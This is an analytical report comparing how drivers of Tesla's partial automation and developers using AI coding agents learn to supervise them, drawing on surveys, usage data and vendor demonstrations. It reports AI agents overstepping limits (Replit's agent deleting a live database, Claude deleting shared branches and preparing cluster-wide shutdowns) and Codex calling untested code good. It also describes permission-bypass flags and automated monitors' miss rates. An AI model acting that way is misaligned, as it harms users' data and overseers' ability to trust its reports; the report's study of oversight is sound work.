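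Exposure is hard to prove even for a large group. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reported that Tesla asked the Ninth Circuit to break up the California class action over its self-driving promises, arguing that there was no proof every member had seen the disputed statement on its website. By October 2026 the drivers were asking the full appeals court to let them proceed as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. If lawyers with access to Tesla's internal documents struggle to show who saw one sentence on a web page, it will be even harder to show who saw a clip on social media.

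### What larger groups of drivers do

Surveys avoid the problem of looking only at crashes. In an IIHS survey of about 600 drivers who regularly use partial automation, published in 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

Super Cruise users came first, although General Motors had mostly shown drivers doing things its system allowed. If company videos of unsupervised driving were the main influence, one would expect Tesla's customers to come first. Driving hands-free every day may have influenced Super Cruise users more than any commercial.

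The gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist is harder to explain in this way, because both systems required hands on the wheel. Tesla's videos could help explain those 30 percentage points, but so could the name Autopilot, the way each car enforces the rule, and differences between Tesla and Nissan buyers. The survey cannot separate these causes because it compared users of different products rather than people who had and had not seen a company's demonstrations. It also measured what people said they were comfortable with, which may differ from what they do on the road.

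Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany on whether the name Autopilot confused drivers. According to Bloom's order, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but a worrying one if those people own the car. McGee knew that his car could not drive itself but was wrong about something narrower, so a survey that asks only whether a car is self-driving will miss beliefs like his.

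Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 people who were testing an early version of Full Self-Driving and had also used standard Autopilot. Drivers said they became complacent with Autopilot as they gained experience. Their hands, feet and eyes relaxed, their minds wandered, and some reported driving hands-free or even falling asleep. The early version of Full Self-Driving made frequent mistakes, and drivers said they had to supervise it constantly, which they found stressful.

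The same people, who had presumably seen the same Tesla videos, supervised the less reliable system more closely. Their experience of each system seems to have mattered more than any general impression Tesla had given them. However, one system was mainly for highways, while the other also handled city streets, where there is more to watch. People who volunteer to test unfinished software are also unusual customers, and the interviews relied on their own accounts of how they drove.

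Cameras in the car solve that last problem. In a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2020, researchers recorded volunteers who borrowed cars for a month. Those driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning, such as looking at their phones more or taking both hands off the wheel. They had not chosen or paid for the cars, so buyers' enthusiasm can't explain the change. A launch video would not easily explain it either, because any video they had seen beforehand should have influenced them from the first day.

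Boredom probably explains part of this increase, and it is difficult to separate from the experience of the system working well. A system that rarely makes mistakes gives the driver a reason to trust it and very little to do. McGee had bought his car partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo, and a phone is tempting on a long, familiar road. He might have picked it up in any car. But an ordinary car drifts out of its lane within seconds when the driver stops steering, which soon teaches the driver to look up, and a car that keeps itself in the lane removes that feedback.

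Drivers' behavior also depends on how much inattention the car allows. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a high degree of control over the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it more than they should. IIHS found signs of the same problem when it lent a Tesla to 14 volunteers for a month each. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings over about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. As the weeks passed, they responded to the warnings sooner, before the car escalated them, but kept doing other things between warnings. They had learned that the car required less than their full attention.

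These studies give more evidence that experience and permissive monitoring influence drivers than that demonstrations do, partly because nobody has looked for the effect of demonstrations. None of the studies recorded which videos, advertisements or posts a driver had seen. If demonstrations affect drivers, the effect should be largest in the first days of ownership, when drivers have little experience with the car. Similarly, in Singer and Jenness's experiment, the gap between the two groups was widest at the start of the drive. A survey of regular users is too late to detect this early effect. Researchers could ask new owners what they had watched before they collected the car and then record their first week of driving, which would cost little more than the studies they already run.

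### When owners make the demonstrations

Drivers also learn from one another. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, August 2026) describes a growing number of clips on Instagram, TikTok and X in which owners sleep, play video games, watch live television or answer email on a laptop while the car drives. Some defeat the car's monitoring and boast about it. Lambert writes that owners used to hide this behavior and now post it for attention.

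A clip like this counts as a vendor demonstration only if Tesla reposts it, but viewers may find it more convincing than anything Tesla could film. The owner has no product to sell and is risking their life, and Henrich's theory predicts that people will believe such displays. Clips from many owners also give the impression that the behaviour is common, which a single company video with one presenter cannot do. A littered floor gave Cialdini's visitors the same impression about dropping handbills.

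These videos may give a badly wrong impression of how most owners behave. A driver who sleeps through an uneventful trip can post the video that evening, while one who crashes is less likely to post anything. Platforms then promote whatever gets attention, and a video of a sleeping driver gets more than one of a driver watching the road. There could therefore be a thousand such clips even if almost all owners supervised the system properly. Viewers could also take the boasting as a sign that the behaviour is forbidden and unusual, since people don't brag about doing what everyone does. In that case, some viewers might respond like the visitors who saw one person litter in a clean garage and became, if anything, more careful.

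Tesla gave owners a reason to make hands-free clips by reposting some in 2024, and Musk has continued to share similar ones. But followers and advertising revenue are also reasons to make them, and people film themselves doing dangerous things in products whose makers never encouraged it, so owners might make these clips without Tesla's attention. The owners filmed are experienced users who have usually found that nothing goes wrong. The stronger concern is about the people watching, especially new owners who have not yet formed habits.

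Tesla is best placed to find out whether the clips it reposts affect drivers. Its cars recorded McGee's 23 lockouts in 2019, and newer ones monitor the driver with a camera. Tesla also knows when it reposted each clip, so it could check whether attention warnings became more frequent in the days after a popular repost, particularly among new owners. Software updates would complicate the comparison, but Tesla releases them to owners at different times, so it could compare drivers who were using the same version before and after the clip appeared.

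## What do the makers of coding agents show about supervising them?

In late January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of developers that when he started using Codex, he had resolved not to give it unsupervised access to his computer. After about two hours he turned on full access, and he never turned it off. "The agent seems to really do reasonable things," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. Larry, the 98-year-old Tesla driver, gave a similar reason for not checking intersections.

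In the same answer, Altman worried that other people would do what he had done. Failures might be catastrophic, he said, but they are so rare that users will come to think "YOLO [you only live once] and hopefully it'll be okay". He feared that society would sleepwalk into trusting complex models before anyone had built the necessary security, and that problems could go unnoticed for weeks or months. OpenAI shared the recording with its developer community as *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*.

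### A confession, a warning and a demonstration

Altman told the story as a lapse, so he left intact the injunctive norm, which is about what users should do. But he also told developers that he, the head of the company, gives Codex full access and expects that other users do too. That is a descriptive norm, about what users actually do. At the next permission prompt, some listeners will remember his worry, and others will remember that he gave up after two hours and nothing bad happened.

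Altman was risking his own computer, which should make his example more persuasive, although unlike most developers he can presumably call on OpenAI's security engineers if something goes wrong. His confession could also make some people more careful. A developer who learns that Altman's resolution failed within an afternoon might put the agent on a machine with nothing valuable on it rather than rely on willpower.

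Altman later did something like that. He told the story again at a Cisco conference on February 3, with a different ending (the date is from PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible*). People had persuaded him that he "really shouldn't have it running like that", according to the transcript in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*. He now had "two laptops until I figure out how this is all going to work".

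Altman did not explain what he keeps on each laptop. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026) takes him to mean that he keeps the agent off his main machine, which seems the natural reading. Someone who copied the January version would give Codex full access to the laptop that holds their files and passwords, while someone who copied the February version would first find it a separate computer. Retellings can easily omit the February ending. For example, Constellation Research's *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* follows the two hours with his general remarks on security and data access.

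Even the February version mixed caution with encouragement. Altman went on to say that giving an agent full use of a computer and a web browser "with all your sessions", meaning the accounts the user is logged in to, leads to "incredible stuff". A second laptop protects the files on the first, but if both are logged in to the same email account, the agent can still send messages from that account. At the same conference, Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's experimental products group, said that letting an AI run a computer on its own was still too big a step for most people, The Jerusalem Post reported.

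### What the vendors write about full access

Altman's January habit conflicted with OpenAI's written advice and would have conflicted with other vendors' advice too. The table compares the full-access settings of four coding agents, using OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and GitHub's command-line instructions for its Copilot agent.

| Agent | Setting | What it removes | The vendor's advice |
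|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` | Approval prompts and the sandbox | "Not recommended" |
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Nearly all prompts and safety checks | Do not use it "outside of isolated environments" |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Routine prompts, the sandbox and automated review | Use it when "you accept the risk and want zero prompts" |
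| Copilot | `--allow-all`, or `--yolo` | Limits on tools, files and web addresses | Consider a sandbox first |

Anthropic gives the firmest warning, that skipping permissions can lead to "dangerous and destructive outcomes". It explains in its documentation that without prompts to catch mistakes, the user's protection is whatever isolates the agent. By default, the model that reviews actions in auto mode blocks Claude from launching another agent with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, although users can launch one that way themselves.

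OpenAI's guidance is less consistent. On one page, it advises people to choose full access only when they "want Codex to act with full access", which gives them no way to decide. On another, it says developers can turn off Codex's own sandbox if they already run Codex inside a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, because the container does the same job. But it warns that a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex login, so developers should do this only with code they trust.

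OpenAI and GitHub also gave the setting a joke name, `--yolo`. Altman used the same word for the attitude that worried him. OpenAI's longer command, which does the same thing, includes the word "dangerously". The shorter name probably makes the setting feel less serious, although nobody has compared how people use the two.

Most vendors no longer recommend approving every action. In May 2026 Cursor stopped offering new users its Ask Every Time mode and made automated review the recommended default, though users can still get a prompt for every action by leaving the list of pre-approved actions empty. In Claude Code's manual mode, the prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which stops most prompts. A presenter who lets an agent run for an hour without approving anything may therefore be following the vendor's advice.

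OpenAI's own researchers recommend a mode in which a second agent reviews any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that full access, by contrast, removes friction "at the expense of oversight". By April 2026 the auto-review mode accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by how much text the models processed. That is a descriptive norm in favour of caution, and it suggests that Altman's January habit was not typical of his company. But OpenAI published this on a technical blog, where it will reach far fewer people than a remark by Altman.

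### How the builders describe their own work

The people who build coding agents often explain how they use them, and some hope their audience will do the same. Chris Nicholson of OpenAI opened a December 2025 session on Codex by hoping every viewer would take away "at least one concrete change in your workflow". The hosts of an OpenAI session in May 2026 wanted viewers to leave with workflows they could use right away. Viewers who adopt these workflows may also pick up the presenters' habits for checking an agent's work.

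Nicholson's OpenAI session, *Vibe Engineering with OpenAI's Codex*, was about building software faster "while keeping humans responsible for every line that ships". Aaron Friel, an OpenAI engineer, asked Codex to rewrite a program in a different language, starting from an empty folder. The program works out which parts of a large codebase need rebuilding after a change. Friel told Codex to test the new version against the old one and to keep a written plan of its progress.

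Friel was unusually open about what viewers were not seeing. The task had taken about 12 hours when he ran it overnight, so the session would show the start and then skip to the results. He had run the experiment several times beforehand. He was using his own modified version of Codex, in which one agent repeatedly reminded the main one of its goals, and he told viewers not to take its features as a promise. Nicholson said Friel would publish the prompts and results.

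The first twenty minutes show how Friel supervises a task too long to watch. He chose one with a clear standard of success, since the old program shows what the new one should do. Romain Huet, who runs OpenAI's work with developers, asked Friel how he keeps up with everything the agent does, and Friel pointed to the plan. He did not claim to read every line as it appeared. A viewer could easily confuse being responsible for every line with reading it, which is a stricter standard.

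Two months later, Codex head Thibault Sottiaux and his colleague Andrew Ambrosino described their routines in Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*. Ambrosino felt as if he had 60 automated jobs running at all times. Every hour or two, one of them resolves conflicts between his code and his colleagues'. One of Sottiaux's jobs picks a random file several times a day and looks for a subtle bug to fix. Some team members like a job that finds bugs they shipped the day before and tries to fix them before anyone notices.

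Sottiaux and Ambrosino also said a lot about checking, although these jobs sound like delegation without supervision. Sottiaux called verification a bottleneck. Developers review their own agent's output and then their colleagues' code, and Ambrosino complained about how much there was to read. The team has also taught Codex to open the app it is working on, click through it and attach screenshots as evidence that a change works. "You cannot delegate understanding," Sottiaux said. The whole interview gives listeners a reasonable picture of supervised work, which they would not get from a clip about the 60 jobs alone.

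Sottiaux did much less checking in OpenAI's *Codex is for Everyone* (2026), a session in May for people who do not write software. He had asked Codex to find the best loaves of bread in San Francisco, list their prices in a spreadsheet and put them on a map. The work took about ten minutes. "I didn't even look at it," he said, probably meaning that he had not watched Codex work. He picked a bakery from the spreadsheet and then opened the finished map, but did not check any prices against a bakery's own list.

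Skipping that check is sensible, because a wrong price for a loaf costs a dollar or two. But Sottiaux also said he hands Codex perhaps a hundred tasks a day, and his examples ranged from tidying the files on his desktop to managing OpenAI's computing fleet. He presumably supervises the fleet work more closely, but viewers saw only the bread example, where mistakes hardly matter. OpenAI's summary of the session mentions a discussion of trust and security, which may have covered some of how he supervises riskier tasks.

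Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, gave a more careful account in a thread on X in January 2026. He runs about five sessions at once in his terminal and more on the web. He usually agrees on a plan with Claude before it edits anything, and he gives it a way to test its work. He wrote that he normally pre-approves commands he knows are safe rather than skipping permission prompts. For very long tasks, he may turn the prompts off and run Claude in a sandbox. Cherny delegates as much as anyone at OpenAI, so his thread is evidence that a builder can explain precautions without making the product look weak.

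The table shows which kinds of supervision came up in each account. It covers only the first twenty minutes of Friel's session and the bread example from Sottiaux's.

| Account | Reviewing the work | Tests | Isolation | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friel, December 2025 | Follows the plan and compares several runs | Compares the new program with the old one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
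| Cherny, January 2026 | Agrees on a plan first | Has Claude test its work | Sandbox for long tasks without prompts | Pre-approves safe commands |
| Altman, February 2026 | Stopped checking after two hours | Not mentioned | Second laptop | Gave them up, then reconsidered |
| Sottiaux and Ambrosino, February 2026 | Two rounds of review | Agent runs the app and takes screenshots | Sandbox | Mentioned as a step for technical users |
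| Sottiaux's bread map, May 2026 | Looks at the finished map | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Altman's story and the bread map include the least about review and tests. They are also the shortest accounts and the easiest to follow without technical knowledge, so they probably reach the most people. But a handful of accounts can't establish a pattern, and careful builders may find their precautions too obvious to mention.

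### Launch videos and a Super Bowl advertisement

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition released several videos to introduce Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. In one, Devin took on a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The customer wanted instructions for running a road-damage detection model on a rented cloud computer. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the video and objected that Devin had not delivered what the customer asked for. He also pointed out that Devin had created some of the errors it was shown fixing, and that timestamps on the screen suggested the work had taken many hours.

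Agents in late 2026 can do far harder work than Devin did in the video, but Brown's criticism still matters because he found these problems only by comparing the video with the original job listing and the underlying code. Ordinary viewers had a few minutes of edited footage, which showed Devin working but not whether a person had checked the result or whether a customer would have accepted it.

OpenAI's videos for the launch of Codex in May 2025 showed engineers sitting alone and talking about how the agent helped them. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, told the team in Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex* that the engineers looked "very lonely". Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI answered that the team had wanted the videos to be as authentic as possible. The videos may well have been authentic, but they left out the second person who is usually involved in code review.

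On the same podcast, Embiricos and his colleague Josh Ma described features meant to make review easier, including short summaries of Codex's changes and reports on whether its tests had passed, with a link to the log. Ma also said that using Codex takes "a leap of faith the first few times", because the agent works for half an hour before the user sees anything. One of the hosts had just tried it. Codex could not work out how to run his project's tests, so it checked only that the code's syntax was valid and declared the code good. He learned this from Codex's report, which viewers of a launch video would not get to read.

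Embiricos was proud that an earlier version of Codex had a "full auto" mode in which OpenAI increased the sandboxing to make up for the missing approvals. Today's full-access mode removes both the approvals and the sandbox. A developer who remembered only that OpenAI's staff let Codex run automatically could choose full access by mistake.

In February 2026 OpenAI advertised Codex to a much larger audience during the Super Bowl. It had released a desktop app that week, which Fortune (2026) described as easier to use than earlier versions and potentially attractive to people who aren't software engineers. Sottiaux told Every that traffic surged quickly after the advertisement aired and put OpenAI's systems under heavy load. He was surprised that people would install a coding app during a football game.

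Such a quick surge is good evidence that the advertisement sent people to the product. OpenAI had also released a new model that week, but that would not explain a jump in traffic just after the broadcast. The surge doesn't show how the newcomers supervised Codex. Ambrosino called the advertisement "a love letter to builders", and Sottiaux said it was meant to inspire people to make something. Most people watching the Super Bowl cannot read code, but Sottiaux said in the same interview that users should probably be able to read it to get the most out of Codex.

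OpenAI's default settings gave these users some protection, whatever they learned from the advertisement. Sottiaux also thought that OpenAI should not ask people without technical knowledge to approve "scary" terminal commands, and he planned a different design for these people in ChatGPT. That is reasonable, because a person who doesn't understand a command can't supervise it by clicking a button. But they still need some way to check the result.

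Faster models make supervision harder to film. According to Sottiaux, in early 2026 OpenAI was testing a model so fast that the first person to see the prototype thought the demonstration was fake. After trying a few prompts, this person said they could not keep up. Ambrosino's team slowed the text slightly to make it appear more smoothly on the screen. Even uncut, real-time footage of such a model would not show a person reading everything before the agent moves on, so a presenter would have to stop and show how they check the finished work.

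Vendors can also use footage to teach supervision. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation for Claude Code includes a clip of a session that begins in auto mode. Each press of a keyboard shortcut changes the mode, first to manual approval and eventually to one in which Claude proposes a plan before editing anything. The clip is dull, and people will probably find it only if they are already reading about permissions. But unlike a written warning to be careful, it shows users how to take back control in a second or two.

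### Can viewers see the protection?

Vendors can reply, with some justification, that their experts work in protected set-ups. Friel started in an empty folder with a reliable test, Cherny turns prompts off only in a sandbox, and Altman eventually got a second laptop. None of them was turning on full access on a family computer, as a beginner might. Experts can demonstrate this way of working without encouraging others to try it unprotected, provided that viewers can see the protections.

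Viewers of a demonstration usually can't tell from the screen whether the agent is isolated. Claude Code displays the current permission mode below the conversation, so an attentive viewer of an uncropped recording could notice that the presenter had bypassed permissions. The terminal itself looks much the same in a container as on an unprotected laptop. Cursor sets a variable that lets programs detect its sandbox, but viewers can't see it. They have to rely on the presenter to mention the isolation, as Cherny did in January and Altman did only the second time he told his story.

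Isolation also solves only part of the problem. A container can stop an agent from deleting a developer's personal files, but it doesn't check whether the code is correct. If the developer releases a faulty payment system built in the container, the container has protected the developer's laptop but not the customers. Sottiaux's team works in a sandbox and still spends much of its time on review, so someone who copied only the sandbox would miss the more laborious part of the team's routine.

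Vendors also reply that newer agents deserve more freedom. This is partly right, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer interruptions, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts push frustrated users towards full access. They want agents to eventually have the same permissions as employees. "We do not live in that future today," they wrote in April 2026, adding in a footnote that it might arrive as soon as late 2026.

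As of late 2026, vendors still hedge. Cursor warned in November that the model reviewing its agent's actions can allow something the user would have blocked. An agent that can act more freely also doesn't necessarily need less review. As Sottiaux pointed out, agents can now produce whole features faster than people can verify them, so a better agent may leave its user with fewer prompts to approve and more finished work to check. A demonstration that ends when the agent finishes doesn't show this checking, which is a growing part of the user's job.

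## Do developers copy the vendors or learn from their own use?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the best record of how developers supervise a coding agent. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the public API that other businesses use to build on its models. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the conversations, so Claude classified them.

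Users choose fully automatic approval in about 20% of their first 50 sessions and in over 40% by their 750th. Interruptions also increase, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

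That interpretation is reasonable, but users don't always interrupt because they caught a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models, so the company doubts that better models alone explain it. Companies also publish launch videos with new models, so the smooth growth is evidence against a sudden effect of demonstrations, but only slight evidence, because Anthropic averaged the data over seven days and the longest turns come from a tiny group of ambitious users.

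### Did the same people change?

Some of the rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% could reflect who keeps using the product rather than what people learn from using it. The approval figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. If a fifth of newcomers always used automatic approval and the rest never did, the share would still reach 40% without anyone changing, provided the first group were about 2.7 times as likely to get to 750 sessions. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the rise is learning.

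Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so the users behind the initial 20% had turned the prompts off with little experience of the product. They may have used other agents before, copied a colleague's settings or watched a presenter work that way. If demonstrations influence permission settings, the effect should be easiest to find among these new users, as it would be among new Tesla owners.

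Users soon spend far more hours working with an AI tool than they spent watching demonstrations of it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Approving without reading

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences. A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has little reason to read the next prompt closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August figure was 97%.

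A careful developer would also approve nearly every harmless command, so those rates don't prove that people stopped reading. But they show why careful reading is hard to keep up. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 5,000 is dangerous, they would see a dangerous one about every 50 working days, after thousands of prompts where reading made no difference.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. Their refusals of a planted dangerous command fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on. They saw no product videos during the sessions, so a demonstration probably doesn't explain the decline. However, each session contained only one planted command, so the experiment compares different sessions, and testers who got through fifty prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start.

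Habituation during the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early on. They may have brought the habit from their own work or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Some may have learned from others that developers don't read these prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

Developers describe the same decline in their own work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions until the requests began to look alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another described giving up on reading code that was due in three hours.

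Some people remove the permission prompts altogether. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets Codex run nearly any program it writes. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in full-access mode.

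A developer who trusts the agent no more than before may still write a rule that lets it act without asking, because they are tired of clicking to approve each action. Permissive settings therefore don't always come from imitation or growing trust, and a vendor that counted every approval as a sign of confidence would overestimate how much its users trust the agent.

### What developers say persuaded them

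Researchers began asking where developers' trust comes from before coding agents were common. For *It would work for me too* (2022), Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who followed online discussions of AI code tools. Most of these tools suggested code as the developer typed, so developers had no commands to approve.

One developer decided to try GitHub's Copilot after watching a YouTube video of someone working with it. Others said they needed to use a tool themselves before deciding how far to trust it, and they often tried to reproduce what they had seen. Another gave up on Tabnine because it didn't live up to an online post's claim that it wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file. In these accounts, other people's examples influenced whether developers tried a tool and what they expected from it, and the developers' own use then confirmed or corrected those expectations.

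Online examples could also make developers more careful. One developer began spending more time checking code after reading about a security breach that Copilot's code had caused.

The interviews can separate imitation from experience only as far as people remember which came first. Cheng and colleagues also recruited people who already took part in online communities, so we would expect at least some of them to have learned something there. Most of the examples discussed in the interviews came from other users, not vendors.

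*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes interviews in the summer of 2025 with another 17 developers, all experienced with agents. One had seen videos about customising what an agent does but had kept the default settings. Another had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it made inconsistent technical decisions in different parts of a project. The first case shows that people don't always copy what they watch, and the second that experience can lead them to supervise more. But these are two people's recollections, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers.

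Surveys reach more people but seldom separate what developers learn from vendors from what they learn through their own use. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% of respondents said that trust in a tool or its maker made them more willing to approve a request, but that answer covered trust from both experience and reputation. A developer who had used an agent for a year and one who had only admired its launch video could both have chosen it. It could easily have been split into two. A separate answer gives clearer evidence of learning from use: 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.

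Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how much freedom they give agents in 11 kinds of work, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. So some developers delegate more than others, almost regardless of the kind of work. Temperament, an employer's rules, past experience or admiration for a hands-off presenter could each produce that pattern, and Wu and colleagues did not try to separate them.

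They also found that developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review commands carefully. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, and the difference was not significant. Reviewing code won't catch an agent deleting a file or reading a password if those actions leave no trace in the code. Vendors who want to teach both habits probably have to show both, because viewers who watch a presenter review code may not learn to read the approval prompts.

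### Copying on camera

On February 2, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted on X about "vibe coding", a way of building software in which he accepted every change the AI made and no longer read the code. Karpathy was a famous expert describing other companies' tools, not a vendor demonstrating its own. Other programmers soon filmed themselves trying vibe coding.

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, collected 35 of these videos and closely studied five, which total about eight and a half hours. In one, a programmer who ran into an error refused to fix it himself because Karpathy's description didn't allow it. This is the clearest case of imitation in any of the studies, since he said whose example he was following. In another, a programmer said she would review a change before releasing it, and a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding", treating Karpathy's description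 of his own habits as a rule for other people.

Most of the programmers did not follow Karpathy's description of vibe coding. They often skimmed the code, tested the results, and came to trust the AI more through repeated checking. One first defined vibe coding as embracing the AI without digging into the code, but then said he didn't believe in following it blindly. Although they were vibe coding in public, what they saw on the screen seems to have influenced them more than Karpathy's description did.

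The programmers may also have supervised less than usual because they were being filmed. One skipped a test to keep the video moving, saying "let's just wing it". Sarkar and Drosos preferred videos with few cuts, so more heavily edited ones might show even less checking. They studied the programmers and not the audience, so their study can't show whether viewers later skipped tests too.

*Good Vibrations?* (2025), another study of vibe coding, argues that trust determines how much authority a programmer gives the AI. One person it quotes described the practice as "just approving pull requests you don't understand" (a pull request is a set of proposed changes), while another recommended reading the code line by line. The quotations show that people use the same label for different levels of supervision, but they don't show whether either person learned the habit from someone else.

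### The influence of colleagues

Microsoft has much better data on whether people follow one another. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) analysed records of tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. For each week, they checked which of an engineer's colleagues had used Copilot's command-line agent in the previous 14 days, and whether the engineer then tried it for the first time.

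Among engineers compared within the same week and broad division, the odds of trying the agent were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it than if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it.

Colleagues mattered less for whether engineers kept using the agent. Murphy-Hill et al. counted engineers as continuing users if they opened it on at least five of their first 14 days. In the same two comparisons, the odds of continuing were 66% and 22% higher. Engineers who had used Copilot a lot in their code editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to stay with it. This fits the idea that people start using a tool because of others and continue because of their own results, although the engineers' work could also explain it.

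The study can't establish that anyone copied a colleague. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that similar engineers tend to work together and might have tried the agent anyway, and that managers may have told their teams to use it. They measured who used the agent but not whether those people read its prompts. They also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

Microsoft held an internal "Agentic Engineering Day" for its engineers, with demonstrations, tutorials and practice sessions, and surveyed attendees two weeks later. Several of the 609 responses described moving to Copilot's agent after the event, and one engineer said the agent had since written nearly all the code in some changes. The attendees had chosen to come and had also practised with the tools, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. Microsoft could learn more by running the event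 twice, randomly assigning engineers to the earlier or later date, and comparing the two groups' usage records between the dates.

### After an agent destroys something

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his live database. He said he had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

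Lemkin had been working with the agent for more than a week, so any trust he had in it could easily have come from his own use. Replit's advertising could have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain what happened. He had also tried to restrict the agent, but he made the mistake of relying on typed instructions while it still had access to the live data. A more cautious launch video would have helped only if it had shown him how to remove that access.

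Anthropic's own staff have had similar problems. The company's internal incident log includes one case in which Claude misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared copy of a project, and another in which it tried to run changes on a live database. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and may mean only the ones on their own computer. Staff have unusually good access to Anthropic's warnings and experts, but an ambiguous request still led to damage. The log contains no evidence that they were imitating a demonstration.

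Anthropic described a more serious near miss in August 2026. During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand parts of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer in auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. This protection didn't depend on what the user had learned about supervision, which is its main advantage over warnings and good examples. It is incomplete, since an earlier version missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

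One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

Heavy users probably hear about more problems and also approve more actions. But even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, the odds of approving without close review were 2.8 times as high among those who knew of a problem as among those who didn't. The two groups could differ in other ways, such as the kind of work they do, so this doesn't show that knowing about a problem makes people careless. It does suggest that knowing about a failure is not enough to keep someone reading prompts, so stronger warnings may not fix the problem.

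### What could a demonstration still change?

Altman turned on full access after using Codex for about two hours, not after watching someone else do it. His story, Anthropic's usage data and the developers who stopped reading familiar prompts all suggest that people supervise agents less over time mainly because of their own experience. This evidence doesn't rule out that demonstrations also have an effect, because none of it shows who had watched one.

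Demonstrations could still influence who tries full access and how early. Developers can't learn from using a setting they've never heard of, and a developer who sees a respected engineer turn it on may do so in the first week instead of the sixth month. Once the prompts are gone, that developer has fewer occasions to reconsider. The demonstration might therefore have a lasting effect, even if the developer truthfully says that their trust came from months of use.

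Months of use can also be misleading. If an agent destroys something important once in 1,000 sessions, a user has about a 47% chance of completing 750 sessions without seeing this happen (0.999^750 ≈ 0.47). Learning from use is better than learning from a selected clip, but it can leave people just as overconfident when failures are rare.

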